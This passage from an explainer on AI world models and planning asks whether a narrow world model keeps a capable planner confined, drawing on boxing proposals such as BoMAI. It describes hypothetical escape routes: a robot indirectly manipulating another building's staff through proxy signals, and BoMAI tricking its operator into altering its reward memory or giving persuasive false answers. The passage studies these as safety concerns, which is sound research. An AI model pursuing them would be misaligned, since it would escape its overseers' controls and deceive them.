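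With this method, failures fell to 0 percent with the cup and 1 percent near the cliff. The encoder and the distance changed together, so the gain doesn't come from the formula alone. But the experiment supports johnswentworth's claim about heuristics, because Hu trained one distance for each environment and used it for many goals.

A planner also has to compare the right parts of the state with the goal. A goal image shows where a cube should be but not how fast it should be moving. *FIRM-WM* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore keeps motion in a separate part of the state, which the model uses for prediction but the planner leaves out of the final comparison. This model succeeded in 88 percent of trials on a cube task, compared with 70 percent for LeWorldModel.

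### What people still supply

Even a planner that accepts new goals depends on decisions that people made in advance:

| Supplied by people | Example | Could a better world model replace it? |
|---|---|---|
| Goal format | An image, a sentence or a temperature | Partly, by representing results in a form that is easier to compare with goals |
| Distance to the goal | Squared difference between image features | Largely, if it also learns which states lead to which |
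| Intermediate goals | Two extra images for picking up a cup | Yes, in the tasks where a slower model has done so |
| Action list | Changes in a gripper's position, angle and opening | Only in part, because it can't add physical controls |
| Time step | A quarter of a second in V-JEPA 2-AC | Largely, by predicting over several timescales |
| End of an episode | 200 steps in the two rooms | Only in part, because people decide how long to wait |

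A planner with perfect predictions and unlimited search would need only a test of whether it had reached the goal. Real planners can try only a tiny share of the possible plans, so they also need a measure of progress, such as distance to the goal.

The best time step depends on how far ahead the planner looks. *Long-Horizon Planning with Latent World Models via Graph Anchors* (2026) follows LeWorldModel in treating five environment steps as one action. In *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models*, the ordinary model predicted better up to one second ahead. Beyond a second and a half, one prediction from the slower model was more accurate than a long chain of short predictions from the ordinary one. A system with both models could choose between them, although people still chose the range of timescales for training.

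The slower model also learns to summarise several small movements as one larger action, which makes long plans easier to find. This extends the action list without new hardware, but every larger action still consists of movements the robot can already make. The format of the actions also matters. Li and colleagues show their model each planned movement as images of the robot. When they instead supplied the raw numbers through a learned encoder, success on new instructions fell from 87 to 24 percent. The images also let a model trained with one type of arm plan for another, with 83 percent success.

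A model can learn to predict when a game will end or when a robot will reach its target. But people decide how many steps a robot may take before a task counts as a failure, based on how much the delay matters to them.

The choice of goal is the hardest part for a world model to replace. A perfect model of the delivery robot's building would predict what happens if the parcel reaches the office or stays in the mailroom. If it also modelled the owner well enough, it could predict which result the owner would prefer. But the planner would act on that prediction only if someone had given it the goal of satisfying the owner.

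## Would a narrow world model keep a capable planner narrow?

Even a planner that accepts new goals can pursue only those its world model can represent. Suppose a robot carries crates from the dock of a warehouse, Building A, to the packing station. Its world model is a map of Building A with two routes, one along the main aisle that takes six minutes and one through the cold store that takes four. A fire door in the aisle leads to a yard and then to Building B, but the map shows the door as a wall and leaves out both the yard and Building B.

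Suppose a route across the yard would take only three minutes, and the robot is strong enough to push the fire door open. But the map predicts that pushing the door does nothing, so the planner chooses the cold store. More search in the same model won't help, as with the delivery hatch the robot had never used. If someone asks for a crate from Building B, the planner finds no plan because no state in the model matches the goal.

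The strongest case for the confinement claim applies to any planner that ranks plans by their predicted results. If two plans differ only in their effect on something the model leaves out, they get the same predicted score, so the planner can't choose one for the sake of that effect.

However, the argument covers only deliberate choices. It also assumes that the world model never changes and contains no proxies for the facts it leaves out.

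### Proposals to limit what an AI models

Some AI safety researchers want to use this kind of ignorance as a safeguard. The essay *Thoughts on Human Models* calls for more work on AI systems that don't model people, mainly because people could then check such a system's work more independently. Suppose people review a city transit network designed by an AI. If the AI has no model of the reviewers, a design that looks good to them is probably good. If it models them well, the design may suit their judgement better than it suits the passengers. The essay adds that a system with an accurate model of human psychology is close to one that manipulates people.

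The essay also acknowledges that such ignorance is hard to achieve. It is difficult to specify what people would find useful without modelling them, and even abstract puzzles contain some information about whoever designed them.

Arbital calls a deliberate gap in a model an "epistemic exclusion" and gives the example of an AI that predicts everything well except what is in your basement. The basement's contents affect things like your electricity bill and your shopping. An AI that learns to predict those may develop something that works as a model of the basement, even if it technically isn't one. Similarly, a mathematician who must never find out whether 333 is prime would have to avoid multiplying 3 by 111. But Arbital notes that a practical exclusion may not have to be perfect, especially if some loss of accuracy elsewhere is acceptable.

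*For Limited Superintelligences, Epistemic Exclusion is Harder than Robustness to Logical Exploitation* discusses a proposal to stop an AI from thinking about distant superintelligences that might exploit it. The post describes this as logically possible but less practical than making the AI resistant to exploitation. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* lists epistemic exclusion alongside safeguards such as low impact and mild optimisation, which limit what the AI does rather than what it models.

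### What a reliable agent must have learned

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove that a robot could not become competent in Building B without any model of it, if competence means reliably achieving a wide range of multi-step goals. Anyone who can observe how such an agent chooses between goals can work out an approximate model of its environment.

The theorem assumes a finite environment with at least two actions and fixed transition probabilities, where every state can be reached from every other. The agent sees the full state, and its policy is deterministic. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, or a choice between several sequences, and its depth is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence. The agent has a failure rate δ if, for every goal of depth up to n, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. For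 example, if δ is 0.2 and the best possible agent would succeed half the time, this agent must succeed at least 40 percent of the time.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) explains how to recover an agent's world model by offering it pairs of incompatible options. Suppose a warehouse lift works 80 percent of the time. A robot can sound its horn, in which case it succeeds if the lift then works at most k times in ten attempts, or flash its lights, in which case it succeeds if the lift works more than k times. Its first action reveals which option it has chosen.

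| k | Chance of at most k successes | Chance of more than k | Better first action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.12 | 0.88 | Flash lights |
| 7 | 0.32 | 0.68 | Flash lights |
| 8 | 0.62 | 0.38 | Sound horn |
| 9 | 0.89 | 0.11 | Sound horn |

A good agent switches from lights to horn between k = 7 and k = 8, so an observer can infer that the lift works about eight times in ten. An agent with a failure rate of 0.2 has to switch at the same point. At k = 7, for instance, the worse option succeeds with probability 0.32, which is less than 80 percent of the better option's 0.68.

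If P is the true probability of a transition and P̂ is the recovered one, the theorem guarantees that

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

A goal with ten attempts at the lift has depth 21, because each attempt takes two sub-goals and the horn or lights add one. With δ = 0.2, the error is at most 0.14 at that depth and at most 0.02 at depth 1,001. Agents that can handle longer goals must therefore have learned more accurate models, but they can still miss rare events. If something happens once in 1,000 attempts, the bound at depth 1,001 is 0.0016, which is larger than the event's probability of 0.001, so the agent may treat it as impossible.

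Richens and colleagues also tested agents in a random environment with 20 states. These agents failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption, but the recovered models were still accurate on average. Cifuentes extends the theorem to agents that choose at random and to environments they can't fully observe, and shows that competence at a smaller set of goals is enough. Goyal and Yadav's *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets* also covers partly observed environments that can return to their starting point.

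The theorem supports part of the confinement claim. A robot that has learned nothing about Building B can't be reliable at long and varied tasks there, but it might still manage a few simple ones. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent can be optimal at goals that depend only on its next step even when nothing about the transition probabilities can be inferred from its policy.

The theorem also concerns the agent's whole policy, not a component that engineers labelled "world model". The robot's map might cover only Building A while its policy network has learned to navigate Building B. Richens and colleagues stress that they prove only that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent plans with it.

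The theorem also doesn't show that a model is sufficient for competence, because it proves only that a competent agent has a model. The planner Scorpion Maidu had a correct model of the Labyrinth domain and still scored zero on it.

### Certifying one transition at a time

The theorem's requirement is very hard to meet when goals are long. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that an imperfect agent will exceed any fixed failure rate below 1 at some goal depth. The proof covers deterministic agents that choose actions using only the current state and the goal. Small weaknesses can compound. If an agent is 1 percent less likely than the best agent to complete a stage, and a goal repeats that stage 100 times, its chance of success relative to the best agent's falls to 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent.

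Lu and colleagues therefore certify individual transitions. They construct goals for which the best possible chance of success depends on only one transition. In the warehouse, they might ask the robot to choose between having the lift work exactly r times in n attempts and exactly r + 1 times, for each r from 0 to n − 1. The robot's choices imply a range for the lift's probability. If the true probability lies in that range, the procedure certifies the transition, and the estimate from the robot's choices is off by at most

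1 / [2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)] + δP(1 − P) / (1 − 2δ)

For the lift, with n = 100 and δ = 0.01, this is 0.007. The bound from Richens and colleagues would be 0.057.

The procedure needs the true probability or a good estimate of it from a simulator or measurements. Engineers can therefore use it to check what the robot knows about a lift they have tested, but not to discover what the robot knows about a building they never thought to measure.

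In one experiment, Lu and colleagues had an agent plan shortest paths through a 625-state maze using an incomplete learned model. They put a key and a door at certified transitions, and a pen and paper at transitions that had failed certification. The agent took a nearly optimal route to fetch the key and open the door. When it had to write on the paper, it behaved erratically and often got stuck in loops.

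The search was the same in both tasks, so this is fairly direct evidence that a planner's reach depends on where its model is accurate. But the agent left the part of the maze that it modelled well and planned badly elsewhere.

Failing certification doesn't prove that the robot lacks a usable model of Building B, either. Lu and colleagues point out that poor performance could come from bad planning instead of a bad model. Confinement depends on the robot having no such model, so engineers can't conclude from its failures in Building B that it is confined.

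### How the robot could get past its map

The simplest way for the planner's reach to widen is for its map to keep growing, as a delivery robot's table does when the robot tries doors that aren't listed in it. Suppose the warehouse robot passes the fire door 200 times a day, and on 1 percent of those passes it picks at random from five equally likely actions, one of which is pushing the door. It has a 94 percent chance of opening the door and discovering the yard within a week.

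The robot might also learn about Building B from data that seem to concern only Building A. Suppose Building B sends crates to the dock on a conveyor. The engineers remove all records of Building B from the training data but keep the crates' arrival times, because the robot needs them to predict deliveries. Whenever the robot sends three crates back, the staff in Building B stop the conveyor for an hour to check for a fault. The model learns that returning three crates leads to an hour without arrivals.

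If the robot loses reward for every crate waiting at the dock, it may now return three good crates to stop the conveyor. It would then be deliberately controlling what happens in Building B, although its model has no map of the building or its staff. The learned pattern plays the same role as the stand-in for Arbital's basement. A model pretrained on internet text and video would start with far more information of this kind.

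### Planning outside a domain and affecting it

A planner can also change things that its model leaves out. Suppose the cold store shares its cooling system with a freezer in Building B, and each trip the robot makes through the store warms the freezer by 0.05 degrees, so 80 trips in a day warm it by 4 degrees. The robot chooses that route because it saves two minutes. It isn't trying to spoil the food, since its model contains no temperatures. A more efficient planner would fit in more trips and do more damage.

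*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) calls parts of the world "delicate" if they are easy to manipulate and it is hard to specify a good reward for them. People's political beliefs are an example. The paper's method scores an action without counting any benefit that comes from changing the delicate part, but the agent still observes that part and responds to it.

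In one example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts, but a person is blocking the short path beside a river. The agent earns 1 for taking the long path and 10 for taking the short one. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short path. The modified agent evaluates its plans as if the person will stay on the path whatever the agent does, so it takes the long path. If the person falls in for some other reason, the modified agent takes the short path.

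The researchers also tested the method in a simulated recommendation system, where users became more interested in whatever topics they saw. The method slowed the change in users' preferences without noticeably harming accuracy. Even random recommendations changed preferences somewhat, and accurate ones changed them faster because they showed users the same topics more often.

Farquhar and colleagues conclude that removing an agent's incentive to control something makes the agent safe only if that thing is "stable", meaning that unintended side effects are unlikely to be bad. A locked freezer with its own cooling system would be stable, unlike the shared one. They say proving stability is an open problem.

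Errors in the model can also take the robot outside. Suppose the map shows a ramp from the dock to the packing station, but the ramp leads down to the yard. If the ramp looks like the fastest route on the map, the planner chooses it and the robot ends up in the yard among the lorries.

Comparing more options makes such a mistake more likely, as with the Sokoban agent's inflated estimates. If each route has an independent 2 percent chance of wrongly looking faster than the best real one, the chance of choosing such a route is about 10 percent with five routes and 98 percent with 200. The robot can therefore still block a lorry in the yard, even though it has no competence there.

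### When confinement would hold

Keeping the robot from planning outside Building A takes more than a narrow map, and keeping it from affecting the outside takes more again:

| Condition | Example in the warehouse | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| No part of the agent has usable information about the outside | The policy network has never trained on data about Building B | Planning outside |
| The model can't grow unchecked | An engineer approves every new entry in the map | Planning outside |
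| Nothing in the model stands in for what people excluded | Crates arrive on a schedule that the robot can't influence | Controlling the outside indirectly |
| No action calls on someone with a wider model | The robot can't send requests to a dispatcher who knows both buildings | Planning through others |
| Model errors can't lead the planner out | The robot uses only tested routes, and a barrier closes the ramp | Straying outside by mistake |
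| Side effects can't get out, or are harmless | Building B's freezer has its own cooling system | Causing unplanned harm |

*Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021) describes a theoretical agent that meets several of these conditions. BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence) runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It exchanges text with the operator, who gives it rewards. Opening the door ends the episode, and BoMAI tries to maximise reward only within the current episode. By the time its actions can affect the outside world, that episode's rewards are fixed, so it has nothing to gain from planning such effects.

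Cohen and colleagues expect BoMAI, if sufficiently advanced, to infer that the outside world exists even if it never observes it. Its confinement therefore depends on learning that changing the outside world won't raise its reward, and it could learn something else. One possible model treats the reward as whatever the operator enters, and another treats it as whatever the computer's memory contains. Both fit the data equally well as long as nobody has tampered with the memory. But with the second model, BoMAI might try to trick the operator into starting a process outside that later alters the memory.

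To make such models less likely, the researchers penalise each model for the memory it needs to simulate events within an episode. Each extra memory cell multiplies a model's initial weight by β, a number between 0 and 1. If β is 0.1, three extra cells reduce the initial weight by a factor of 1,000. Simulating the outside world while the door is closed takes extra memory, so the penalty favours models in which the outside is frozen until the episode ends.

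Cohen and colleagues prove that, as β approaches 0, the probability that BoMAI eventually settles on harmless models approaches 1. The proof assumes that any sufficiently accurate harmful model needs more memory than a true model of the environment. As preliminary evidence, they compared ten simulated control tasks and found that larger environments generally needed wider neural networks. This comparison doesn't directly test whether adding the outside world to a model of the room takes more memory. BoMAI would also need far too much computation to build.

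Even then, BoMAI could affect the outside world through its answers. It earns reward for convincing the operator, so it may give a persuasive but wrong answer, and the operator may act on it after leaving the room. Cohen and colleagues don't consider this failure dangerous, because people could discover the mistake and adjust how they use the system.
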